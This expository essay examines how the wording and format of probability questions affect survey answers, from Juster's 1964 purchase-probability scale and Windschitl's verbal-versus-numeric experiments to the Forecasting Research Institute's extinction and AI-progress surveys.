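Juster concluded that a survey of intentions is "simply a less efficient way" of finding out probabilities. He had good evidence that his probability survey worked better than the intentions survey, but the two surveys differed in much more than wording.

The question about chances always came second, after the first interview might have prompted a family to think about its car. The second interview also had a longer introduction explaining the scale, and it opened with practice questions about the chance of moving house. In about a quarter of cases, a different member of the household answered the second time. The change of respondent seems to have mattered little, because intenders' answers were almost as widely spread when the same person answered both times.

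The probability survey also collected more information. It offered eleven answers instead of a handful, for three periods instead of two. The six-month chance alone explained about 11% of the variation in car purchases, hardly more than the 9% for all the intentions answers together, while the twelve-month chance alone explained about 18%. The longer period can't account for the whole gain, since the intentions survey also asked about twelve months, but much of the gain evidently depended on which probability question Juster used. A scale from 0 to 10 for how seriously a household was considering a car might have done nearly as well. The Plan-o-meter's poor results are only weak evidence against this, because its 0 meant having no plans and most of its numbers had no explanation.

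The small samples weaken only some of the findings. There were 67 purchases in all, and many of the groups Juster compared contained fewer than ten households, so his finding that he learned little about intenders from the probability answers could easily be due to chance. The strike is less of a worry because it affected only new cars, and the probability answers had their clearest advantage with used cars, where the F ratio for intentions fell from 6.9 to 0.4.

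The experiment leaves little doubt that people who say they have no plans can still give informative answers when asked for the chances. It doesn't show whether the word "chances" made the difference or whether the finer scale and the practice did. A split-sample experiment could test this by giving both groups eleven numbers and the same introduction.

### Eight chances in ten of buying one of four appliances

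For six household appliances, including refrigerators, washing machines and television sets, the probability answers again predicted purchases better than intentions did. But intentions kept some predictive value of their own, with an F ratio that fell only from 8.0 to 4.1. High probability answers were also poor predictors. Households that gave an appliance a 7, 8 or 9 for the next twelve months had bought it within six months in only 18% of cases, and those that answered 10 had done so in 23%.

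Juster worried that people were rating each item by their chance of buying anything on the list. Suppose a household thinks there are eight chances in ten that it will buy one of four equally likely appliances. The right answer for each appliance is 2, but the household may well answer 8 four times because it is seriously considering all of them. A researcher who adds up those answers would expect 3.2 purchases, when the household expects 0.8. The instructions did not cover how answers for different items should fit together.

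Answers like this would produce high numbers with low purchase rates, as in the survey, but there are other explanations. Juster counted the purchases after only six of the twelve months. People also tend to buy appliances when they move house, and the interviewers lost track of some of the households that moved. Juster did not claim to know which explanation was right. Parackal (2004) later returned to the problem, making mutually exclusive behaviours one of the two subjects of a doctoral thesis, *A Methodological Investigation of the Juster Scale*.

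### From the Juster scale to "percent chance"

The eleven-point card of 1964, with its phrases and odds, is now known as the Juster scale. Juster thought the only conclusive test would be whether it could track changes in purchases over time. The Census Bureau provided such a test when it replaced its intentions survey with a probability survey in 1966, as Edwards (2011) recounts in *Observing Attitudes, Intentions and Expectations (1945-1973)*. The new survey did not predict the fall in new car sales that began in late 1969 or register it as it happened. The Bureau ended the survey in 1973.

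This was a serious failure for a forecasting tool, but it is weaker evidence about the wording. Juster had warned that even accurate probabilities would mislead forecasters if an unforeseen event changed many households' plans at once. A large sample averages out individual bad luck, but not the effects of a recession. There is also no sign that questions about plans would have predicted the fall in sales.

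Market researchers had more success with the scale. Gan, Esslemont and Gendall in 1985 and Day and colleagues in 1991 found that probability scales gave more accurate forecasts than intention scales. Brennan and Esslemont, in *The accuracy of the Juster Scale for predicting purchase rates*, obtained quite accurate estimates of market shares and purchase rates for brands of everyday goods. However, the scale's performance has varied considerably between studies, and part of the variation seems to come from how researchers introduce it. The practice questions and long introduction used in 1964 therefore look more important now than they may have then.

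Juster trusted the phrases on the card least. He wondered whether they had caused people to understate their chances, and he reported that the Census Bureau was testing a scale that showed only the odds. Early results suggested that the phrases probably did make answers less accurate.

Later economic surveys mostly asked for chances too. The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older people that Juster directed when it began in 1992, asked people for their chances of living to 75, at first on a scale from 0 to 10 and later from 0 to 100. Economists have since asked households similar questions about their incomes, their jobs and, in Bover's 2015 study of subjective probabilities, future house prices. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski's 2017 review, covers such questions about the wider economy. In the legal literature, *How Purchase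 Probability Scales Can Shed Light on Consumer Purchase Intentions* presents these scales as more reliable than asking people directly whether they expect to buy.

Since 2013, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked a panel of American households every month for the "percent chance" of events such as losing a job in the next year. Respondents don't have a card with "slight possibility" printed beside 2 in 10, so a worker who thinks losing their job is unlikely has to decide whether that means 5% or 20%.

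## Do words and percentages measure the same uncertainty?

Juster found that numerical chances predicted car purchases better than statements about plans. Thirty years later, Windschitl and Wells (1996) reported an advantage for words in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*. In three experiments, people judged how likely an event was, using either phrases such as "very likely" or numbers such as "80% chance". The verbal answers changed more when the situation changed in the first experiment, better predicted which uncertain option people preferred in the second, and better predicted what people intended to do in the third.

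Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, describes the third experiment, in which participants read scenarios with unknown outcomes, including one in which they might have won a television and a video recorder. They rated, in words or numbers, how likely it was that they had won. Later they reread the scenario and said what they would do, such as how many miles they would travel to check on the prize. The verbal ratings predicted these intentions significantly better than the numerical ones.

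This does not contradict Juster's result. He compared words about plans with numbers about chances, whereas everyone in the 1996 experiments judged likelihood. He also counted real purchases, while Windschitl and Wells asked people to imagine their own behaviour. Numbers could be better for forecasting events, and words for forecasting how people react to them. For example, someone's feelings about whether they have won a television do not affect whether they have won, but probably do affect how far they would drive to find out.

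### The same odds against different rivals

The difference between the two scales is easiest to see when the odds are known. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, asked students to imagine a charity raffle with six players and 88 tickets. The student held 21 tickets, which gave a 23.9% chance of winning, and the other five players held the remaining 67. In one version, no rival held more than 15 tickets. In the other, a player called Mary held 52. (Windschitl's summary two years later gives 22 tickets against 56, but the students saw 21 against 67.)

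Half of the 192 students answered on a scale of eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", with "as likely as unlikely" in the middle. The other half chose a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Windschitl and Wells scored both scales from 0 to 10.

Two other scenarios used the same design. In one, a girl reaches without looking into a jar that holds two chocolate-chip cookies and seven others, which are either seven different kinds or all oatmeal. In the other, which had already appeared in the 1996 paper, a student called Randy cleans 30 of a university's 50 classrooms each week, and either one person or four people clean the other 20. Participants judged how likely it was that Randy had cleaned a particular room, using longer, 21-point scales.

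| Scenario | True chance | Scale | Average, several weak rivals | Average, one strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 24% | Words | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Raffle | 24% | Percentages | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Cookie jar | 22% | Words | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Cookie jar | 22% | Percentages | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Classrooms (21 points) | 60% | Words | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Classrooms (21 points) | 60% | Percentages | 12.3 | 11.7 |

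In all three scenarios, the verbal answers were significantly higher when the rivals were weak, while the percentages hardly changed. Windschitl and Wells think people get an intuitive sense of certainty by comparing an outcome with its strongest rival. Holding 21 tickets feels promising when nobody else has more than 15, and discouraging when Mary has 52. To work out the probability, a player has to compare the 21 tickets with all 67 others, regardless of who holds them.

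The distribution of raffle tickets significantly affected the words but not the percentages. The gap between those effects was small enough to be due to chance, so the raffle alone does not establish that the two scales behave differently. The gap was significant for the cookies and narrowly missed significance for the classrooms. All three gaps are in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

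Students who expected to answer in words might have added up the tickets carelessly. To rule this out, Windschitl and Wells gave 152 people a weather map showing a 27% chance that a hurricane would hit their town. People were more concerned when the remaining 73% was divided among six other stretches of coast than when a single stretch had 70% (7.0 against 6.1 on a nine-point scale), but their inclination to flee averaged 7.3 with both maps. In another study, 80 participants chose between two raffles with 25 places each, and 65% avoided the one in which another person held seven places, although their own chance of winning either raffle was 1 in 25.

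How certain people feel can vary even when an expert's exact forecast stays the same. In one experiment by Windschitl and Weber, participants read that a doctor had told a traveller she had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They felt more certain that she would catch it when she was going to India than when she was going to Hawaii.

### Two candidates who both look likely to win

If exactly one of two outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to 100%. Windschitl tested in 2000 whether people's sense of certainty follows this rule. He told 440 students about several situations, including a political award with two candidates left. Both candidates looked like strong contenders in one version, while neither seemed to suit the award in the other. Students judged each candidate's chances using either percentages or the eleven phrases, and Windschitl added up each student's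 two scores.

The percentages nearly followed the rules of probability. Two percentages that add up to 100% give a total score of 10. The average total was 9.9 when both candidates looked weak and 10.5 when both looked strong, and 79% of the students who gave percentages made them add up to exactly 100%. With words, the corresponding averages were 10.3 and 12.4. Students who thought one candidate "extremely likely" to win could still call the other "fairly likely".

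The evidence is the rise of about two points in the verbal total, which should have stayed the same if every gain in certainty about one candidate had been matched by a loss for the other. A total above 10 is not itself a mistake, because no rule fixes what "extremely likely" plus "fairly likely" should add up to. Other ways of scoring the phrases gave essentially the same results. In a second scenario with two outcomes, the verbal total rose by only 0.7, not significantly more than the 0.5 for percentages. In a third, which another 151 students answered only in words, it rose by 1.8.

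The percentages also added up to more than 100% when there were more than two outcomes. For a Senate race with three candidates, the average total was 115% in the weak version and 126% in the strong one. For a crime with four suspects, it was 132% in both. Asking for percentages evidently makes people follow the rules of probability only when the rules are easy to apply, as with two outcomes, where someone who writes 70% can see at once that 30% is left. Juster therefore seems to have had reason to worry that a household expecting to buy only one appliance might give eight chances in ten to each of four.

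### Does asking for a percentage change the judgement?

Windschitl and Wells explain their results by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. *Rule-based* thinking is slow and deliberate and can use formal rules, as when someone divides 21 by 88. *Associative* thinking is quick and intuitive and often produces only a gut feeling. They argue that a request for a percentage prompts rule-based thinking, partly because people know that a percentage can be right or wrong, while a request for a phrase lets them go by feeling. If they are right, the wording of the request changes the judgement people make as well as how they report it.

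The alternative is that people have both a belief about the odds and a gut feeling all along, and the wording affects which one they report. Windschitl himself moved towards this view in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood* (2003), where he proposed that the perceived likelihood of a danger has two components. He gave the example of people who know that flying is safer than driving but still feel very uneasy on a plane. Respondents could take a question such as "How likely is it that you will get skin cancer?" to be about either component. Some presumably report a belief and others a feeling, and the researcher cannot tell how many do each.

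If percentages prompt a different kind of thinking, giving one should change the decisions people make next. Windschitl tested this in the 2000 paper with 372 students and two imaginary people. Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description strongly suggested both. Pat was either a teacher or a librarian, but his description suggested neither. Half the students could bet five dollars on "Sally is a politician" or "Pat is a teacher", and the other half on "Sally is a journalist" or "Pat is a librarian".

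Anyone who thinks Sally is probably a politician should think she is probably not a journalist, so bets on Sally and on Pat should roughly balance across the two versions. But 70% of the students who bet straight away chose Sally, apparently because whichever job the bet mentioned seemed to fit her. Among students who had first given percentages for all four jobs, 58% chose her. The difference was larger than chance would explain, so giving the percentages first affected how students thought about the bets.

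The percentages may not have caused it. The questions named all four jobs, so students had to consider that Sally might be a journalist before they bet on her being a politician. Rating the same four jobs in words might have had the same effect, but no group in the experiment did that. Windschitl's earlier doctoral thesis, *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it* (1996), reported five experiments in which participants gave percentages, verbal ratings or neither before making judgements, decisions or bets. The experiments did not provide the expected support for the idea that percentages prompt a different way of thinking.

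There is more direct evidence that people can hold two conflicting judgements at once. In an experiment that Windschitl described in 2003, participants read that 12% of women had a certain disease. They felt that women were more vulnerable to it when the figure for men was 4% than when it was 20%. A further study used this contrast to create cases in which people believed one disease was objectively more common among women but intuitively expected the other. A single judgement reported on two scales seems unlikely to produce this conflict.

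An experiment could test the two accounts by keeping the scale the same and changing the question. Two groups of raffle players would answer on a scale from 0 to 100, one giving their actual chance of winning and the other their gut feeling. If the numbers themselves prompt rule-based thinking, Mary's 52 tickets should make little difference to either group. If people report whichever judgement the question asks for, her tickets should lower the gut feelings but leave the stated chances unchanged. Windschitl suggested asking each person for both answers on the same line, but in 2003 he knew of no test of the idea. The evidence so far seems to somewhat favour the view that people have two judgements to report, although both accounts could be partly right.

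The difference between the scales may also matter less in ordinary surveys than in these scenarios. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a probability scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales and found fairly similar results and equal reliability. This is compatible with the raffle experiment, because Windschitl and Wells looked for differences between events with identical odds. When people judge many events, some likely and some not, both kinds of scale will usually rank them in much the same order.

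Which scale is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compared two numeric formats with two rating scales and a visual scale, using events whose real probabilities were available. The numeric formats generally tracked those probabilities best. If people's answers on a scale change with who else holds the raffle tickets, the scale is a poor test of whether they know their odds, but it may be a good way to predict which raffle they will enter.

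### When 50 means "I don't know"

A person who answers 50% may think an event is as likely as not, or may have no idea how likely it is. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that many people use 50% to mean the latter, and this habit probably also contributed to the peak at 5 on Juster's Detroit card. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they can't tell, and a respondent with only a percentage scale can express this by writing 50.

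When people write 50% to mean "I don't know," they distort averages, especially for rare events. Suppose 80 out of 100 people put their chance of catching a disease at 10%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The average is 18%, nearly twice the estimate of the people who have an opinion. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the public exaggerates the risk.

The layout of the question affects how often people answer 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked a nationally representative Dutch sample for their chances of dying, getting the flu and experiencing other health-related events. They randomly assigned each person to type a number between 0% and 100%, click on a line covering the same range, or use that line with a magnifier that appeared after the first click. Both versions of the line produced fewer answers of 50% than the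 typed format, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers.

However, people who did not know the answer may have clicked near the middle and landed on 47 or 52. The lines also reduced answers of 0% and 100%, which suggests that answers of 50% fell partly because an exact number is hard to hit on a line. If so, the drop would make uninformed guesses harder to spot without removing them. But answers on the lines were, if anything, slightly more closely related to people's health and behaviour than typed numbers were, so the lines probably did more than shift the same guesses slightly away from 50%. Respondents also rated the survey most highly when it used the plain line.

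### Why words cannot be converted into percentages afterwards

Researchers often convert verbal answers into numbers. With five categories from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", an obvious method is to space them evenly at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* (Brownback, 2026) describes two online surveys in which Americans, about 1,200 in each, said what such categories meant to them.

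Respondents generally gave the "unlikely" categories higher probabilities than even spacing implies, and the "likely" categories lower ones. A customer who moves from "somewhat unlikely" to "somewhat likely" has therefore changed their mind by less than the 40 points an analyst would record. On a seven-point scale, some neighbouring categories had almost the same probability, and people had particular trouble with those containing "slightly". Careless answers may partly explain why the probabilities were closer to the middle, since someone who misjudges "extremely unlikely" can go at most 10 points below 10% but up to 90 points above it.

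More accurate averages would help with the spacing, but an average still hides the differences between people. In the Arkansas surveys, the probabilities varied least for "extremely unlikely" and generally most for "extremely likely", the category a company forecasting sales would most want to rely on.

Some organisations try to prevent the problem by publishing a range for each phrase. US intelligence agencies' guidelines, for example, define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers interpret the phrases accordingly. They showed 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and most likely probability the writer had in mind. They measured agreement by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the full span of the two ranges. A reader who took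 "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% had an overlap of 10 points out of a span of 19, or 53% agreement.

Average agreement was 32% when readers saw only the phrases and 66% when the official range followed each phrase in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, improved agreement much less. This may be because people don't look at them, since readers in an earlier study of climate reports opened a linked table only about one time in eight. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, a study with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021) also found that numbers, with or without words beside them, produced better agreement with a standard scheme than words alone.

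The 66% measures how closely readers' ranges matched the official ones, not how many readers understood the phrases. Someone who reads "very unlikely (5–20%)" and answers 10% to 15% is within the official range but scores only 33%, because narrower answers score lower. The 66% may therefore understate how well readers understood the bracketed phrases. The doubling from 32% to 66% is still good evidence that the phrases alone did not convey the intended ranges.

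Even if everyone agreed on what each phrase meant, converting the raffle answers to percentages would give the wrong probabilities. Windschitl and Wells ordered their eleven phrases by asking people to translate them, and the typical translation of "quite likely" was 80%, the figure at the same step of the percentage scale. If an analyst matched every phrase to the percentage at the same step, the verbal average of 6.1 would become 61%. Students who saw the same raffle and answered in percentages put their chance of winning at 33% on average. When Mary held most of the other tickets, the converted average would fall from 61% to 53%, while the average percentage answer fell only from 33% to 31%.

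## How far can the format of a probability question move the answer?

People can give very different answers to two questions that both ask plainly for a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humans would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

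The survey accompanied a forecasting tournament that Williams describes in a post written with the institute. The tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). On the percentage question, the graduates' answers had looked much like those of the two groups, whose medians were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

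The graduates also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 2% in the first format and 1 in 30 million in the second. The medians for AI and for extinction from any cause both fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the median for AI stayed at about half the other.

### Odds, examples or both?

The institute asked for odds instead of a percentage and, at the same time, began showing respondents ten events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

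Either change could have lowered the answers. People usually see percentages in election and weather forecasts, where most lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in connection with lotteries, so being asked for odds may alone have made them think of a small number. People may have learned from the examples how rare some events are, or may just have copied the small numbers in them. Everyone had also answered the percentage question first, so a few may have reconsidered, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

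A survey could separate the two main causes, the answer format and the examples, by randomly assigning people to four groups that answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. In an online discussion of the survey, one reader suggested a variation in which one group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). If the odds format were responsible for the tiny probabilities people gave, the second group would still give them.

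The institute did try changing the examples. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey that left out the rarest events. Several respondents chose the lowest number that remained on the list. Karger thought they might have a poor sense of small probabilities, or might only be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they only meant that the risk was very low, they were choosing a position on the list, and their numerical answer depended on which number the researcher had put there.

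Examples can also raise an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and Karger said he did not know whether examples improve answers on average.

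### Lists that suggest what is normal

A list of possible answers may influence people in the same way as a list of examples. One online survey about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI offered 33 answers from 0.0001% to 100%, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. A researcher who had run a similar survey with a blank box objected that so many low options would make low answers seem normal. The low answers also came first, and on the researcher's screen, reaching 65% took three pages of scrolling, though the researcher doubted that the order mattered much.

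The middle answer on this list was 20%, but it would be 50% on a list from 0% to 100% in equal steps. In the German television experiment, people seem to have taken the middle of the range as typical, and people who are unsure of a probability could do the same. A split-sample experiment with the two lists would show whether they do.

Equally spaced choices can also distort answers. If the choices are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, a person who believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 must either call the event impossible or give a probability 100 times higher than they believe.

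### Does 0% mean "never"?

People can face the same choice when they type their own answers. If a box accepts only whole percentages, chances below 1 in 200 round to 0 and chances above 199 in 200 round to 100. Some respondents will round, while others will write 1 to avoid saying "never".

A few people who avoid 0 can greatly raise the average. Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If 90 write 0% and 10 write 1%, the average is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the chance they all believe in.

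The census of readers of LessWrong, an online forum, counts an answer of 0% as "epsilon", a mathematical term for a positive amount as small as one likes, and 100% as "100 minus epsilon". Respondents can therefore write 0 without claiming to be certain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 0% more strictly, as meaning that the event was certain never to occur. Someone who puts an event at 1 in 10,000 could answer 0 in the census or on Juster's 1964 card, where 0 included "almost no chance", but not in the 2025 survey.

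The census also warns people about decimals. Someone used to writing probabilities from 0 to 1 might type 0.5 to mean 50%, but in the census that means half a percent, or 1 in 200. Without this warning, a researcher could record some answers as a hundredth of what people meant.

The meaning of 0 is especially important when researchers combine forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the institute's tournament, found some forecasts of exactly 0, mostly from superforecasters. The analyst supposed that these meant "astronomically low" and left them out. Some of the combined figures were geometric means, calculated by multiplying all n forecasts and taking the nth root, so a single 0 would have made the result 0.

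Replacing each 0 with a small number avoids this problem, but the result depends on the number chosen. Suppose nine forecasters say 1% and one says 0%. The geometric mean is 0.63% if the analyst counts the 0% as 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% if the analyst counts it as 1 in a trillion. Leaving it out gives 1%, but ignores the person who thought the risk was lowest. The median is 1% in all three cases.

### Making room for rare events

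Decimals solve the rounding problem only for people comfortable with numbers such as 0.0001%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for chances below 1%, expected frequencies such as "1 in 1,000" may be more useful than percentages. But it warns that readers can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. A worried respondent who makes this mistake when filling in "1 in X" could type a very large X and appear unconcerned.

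Another solution is a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies or divides the probability by the same amount. *The Improbability Scale* proposes one such measure:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

Here p is the probability, and each extra point means that the event is ten times less likely. A certain event scores 0, and being struck by lightning within a given year scores 5.4. The two formats treat the same probabilities very differently:

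| Chance | Whole-number percentage | Improbability Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 15,000,000 | 0 | 7.2 |

In a whole-number percentage box, the last three chances have to be entered as the same number, but on the Improbability Scale, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are three points apart. The graduates' two median estimates of the chance of human extinction, 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million, differ by about six points on that scale.

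The Improbability Scale has the opposite weakness for likely events, since chances of 90% and 99% score 0.05 and 0.004. A scale that uses log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) treats both ends alike, with a 1 in 1,000 chance scoring about −3 and a 999 in 1,000 chance about +3.

A logarithmic scale can also suggest an answer. If an Improbability Scale ran from 0 to 10, its midpoint of 5 would stand for 1 in 100,000. People who choose the middle because they have no idea would seem to consider the event very unlikely, though on a percentage scale they would have answered 50%. Researchers can avoid showing a midpoint by first asking whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then asking for a more exact figure. But they still have to decide where the ranges begin and end.

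### Are specialists less affected?

The institute has not given its superforecasters or experts the version with odds and examples, so nobody knows how much it would change their answers. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the discussion that followed *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities.

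This seems plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be important. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from 1% to 1 in 100,000.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans for studying small probabilities. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too high a probability when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about rare events, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying out questions in which people judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

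At the time of the 2024 interview, Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on how to ask about low probabilities. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, but the researchers had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. Experiments like this can use events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning, but they can't show directly which format works best for human extinction, which has no known rate.

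### Asking for a year or for a chance

There is better evidence that specialists' answers depend on the format when the question is about timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers were asked for the chance of this happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* format). The other half were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* format).

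Questions in both formats are about the same beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. In the fixed-probabilities format, she answers 5, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-years format, she answers 50% for 20 years and 90% for 50 years, and her answer for 10 years should fall between 10% and 50%.

To compare the groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 17 years for the group given fixed probabilities and at 34 years for the group given fixed years. There was a gap in the same direction in the survey's earlier rounds. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and found an effect of this format in every question about timing.

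One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities format leaves less room for doubt that the event will ever happen. A sceptic who is given three fixed years can answer 5% for each, but one who is given fixed probabilities has to name a year by which the chance is 90%. The sceptic could name a year a thousand years away, but may instead take the question to imply that the event will happen in the foreseeable future. The surveys did not test this explanation.

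Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their combined date for a 50% chance was 2047, but it would have been about 2040 with fixed probabilities alone and about 2057 with fixed years alone. The survey could still detect a change of opinion, because the 34 years from fixed years alone was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

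### All tasks or all occupations?

The same surveys found an even larger gap between two descriptions of the event. Some researchers, chosen at random, answered about machines doing every task, and others about machines being able to do every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
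| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecasts are now several years old, but the gap persisted across all three surveys. The gap is surprising because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks.

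Grace and colleagues did not know the cause, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have judged when employers would adopt the machines, although the 2023 instructions were to consider only whether the machines would be capable.

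People who answered about occupations also had more preparation. In 2023, they first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Occupations can't all be automatable until the hardest one is, so this exercise gave them a reason to choose a late date. The word "every" should have made the other group consider the hardest tasks too, but nobody asked them to name one. An experiment that gave both groups the same preparation and the same assumption about science would show how much of the gap comes from the words "tasks" and "occupations".

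## When does a probabilistic wording ask a different question?

Adding or removing probabilistic wording can change which quantity people are asked to estimate. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts one question about future progress in AI, but its report described their answers as if it had asked a different one.

The question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at that date as the best match for what had happened. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The report presented the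 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

### A chance, a verdict and a share

A critic of the survey used an invented forecaster to show why this matters. She thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. She also thinks the panel could misjudge it. If progress has been rapid, she sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and if it hasn't, a 20% chance. Her overall chance of a "rapid" verdict is therefore:

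0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

She should answer 23% if asked whether progress will be rapid and 36% if asked whether the panel will call it rapid. The second figure is higher mainly because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid, which makes it more likely that the panel will call it rapid by mistake.

The LEAP question was about the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", not about either of these chances. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 13 if it hasn't. She has two predictions but can give only one number. Their average, weighted by her beliefs, is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members (37%). The median is 13 members (23%), because she thinks that outcome is more likely.

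She should give the average if the institute's penalty grows with the square of her error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the error. According to the critic, the institute squares the errors, so she should answer 37%. The median matches her 23% chance of rapid progress only by coincidence.

The gap can be larger when working back from the chance of the verdict to the chance of rapid progress. A forecaster who trusts the panel to the same degree and gives a 23% chance of a "rapid" verdict must put the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%. If everyone expected a unanimous and correct panel, the chance of rapid progress, the chance of the verdict and the average share would all be the same. Nobody knows how reliable the real experts expected the panel to be, so the published 23% can't be converted into a chance of rapid progress.

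A predicted share also leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it may both answer 30%. Similarly, in an election forecast, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

It is unclear how many participants noticed any of this. The three scenario descriptions run to about two pages and don't repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster who took part later admitted answering as if the question were about the chance of each scenario. In a footnote, the institute's own staff described the question as being about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario, so participants could easily have made a similar mistake. Murphy and colleagues had already excluded another question, about AI teaching tools in schools, because so many people had misinterpreted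 it.

### Why ask about the panel at all?

After the criticism, the institute corrected the wording of its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors also agreed that "best matching" belonged in the description of the results. Someone who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to treat "slow" as the best match, so a high number for "slow" does not necessarily mean that people expect that scenario to come true.

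The institute defended the question itself. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so researchers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Asking about the panel also helps because a participant who will call progress rapid whatever happens may still give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. The institute added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and the critic did not dispute the rest of the report.

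These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but the answers still don't measure beliefs about progress. The institute could have asked for those beliefs as well. In the same survey, it asked for the probabilities of different levels of AI's impact on society, told participants it would not score the answers because the matter was "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. The critic similarly recommended asking directly about the chance of rapid progress, then asking at least one question about the panel that can be scored.

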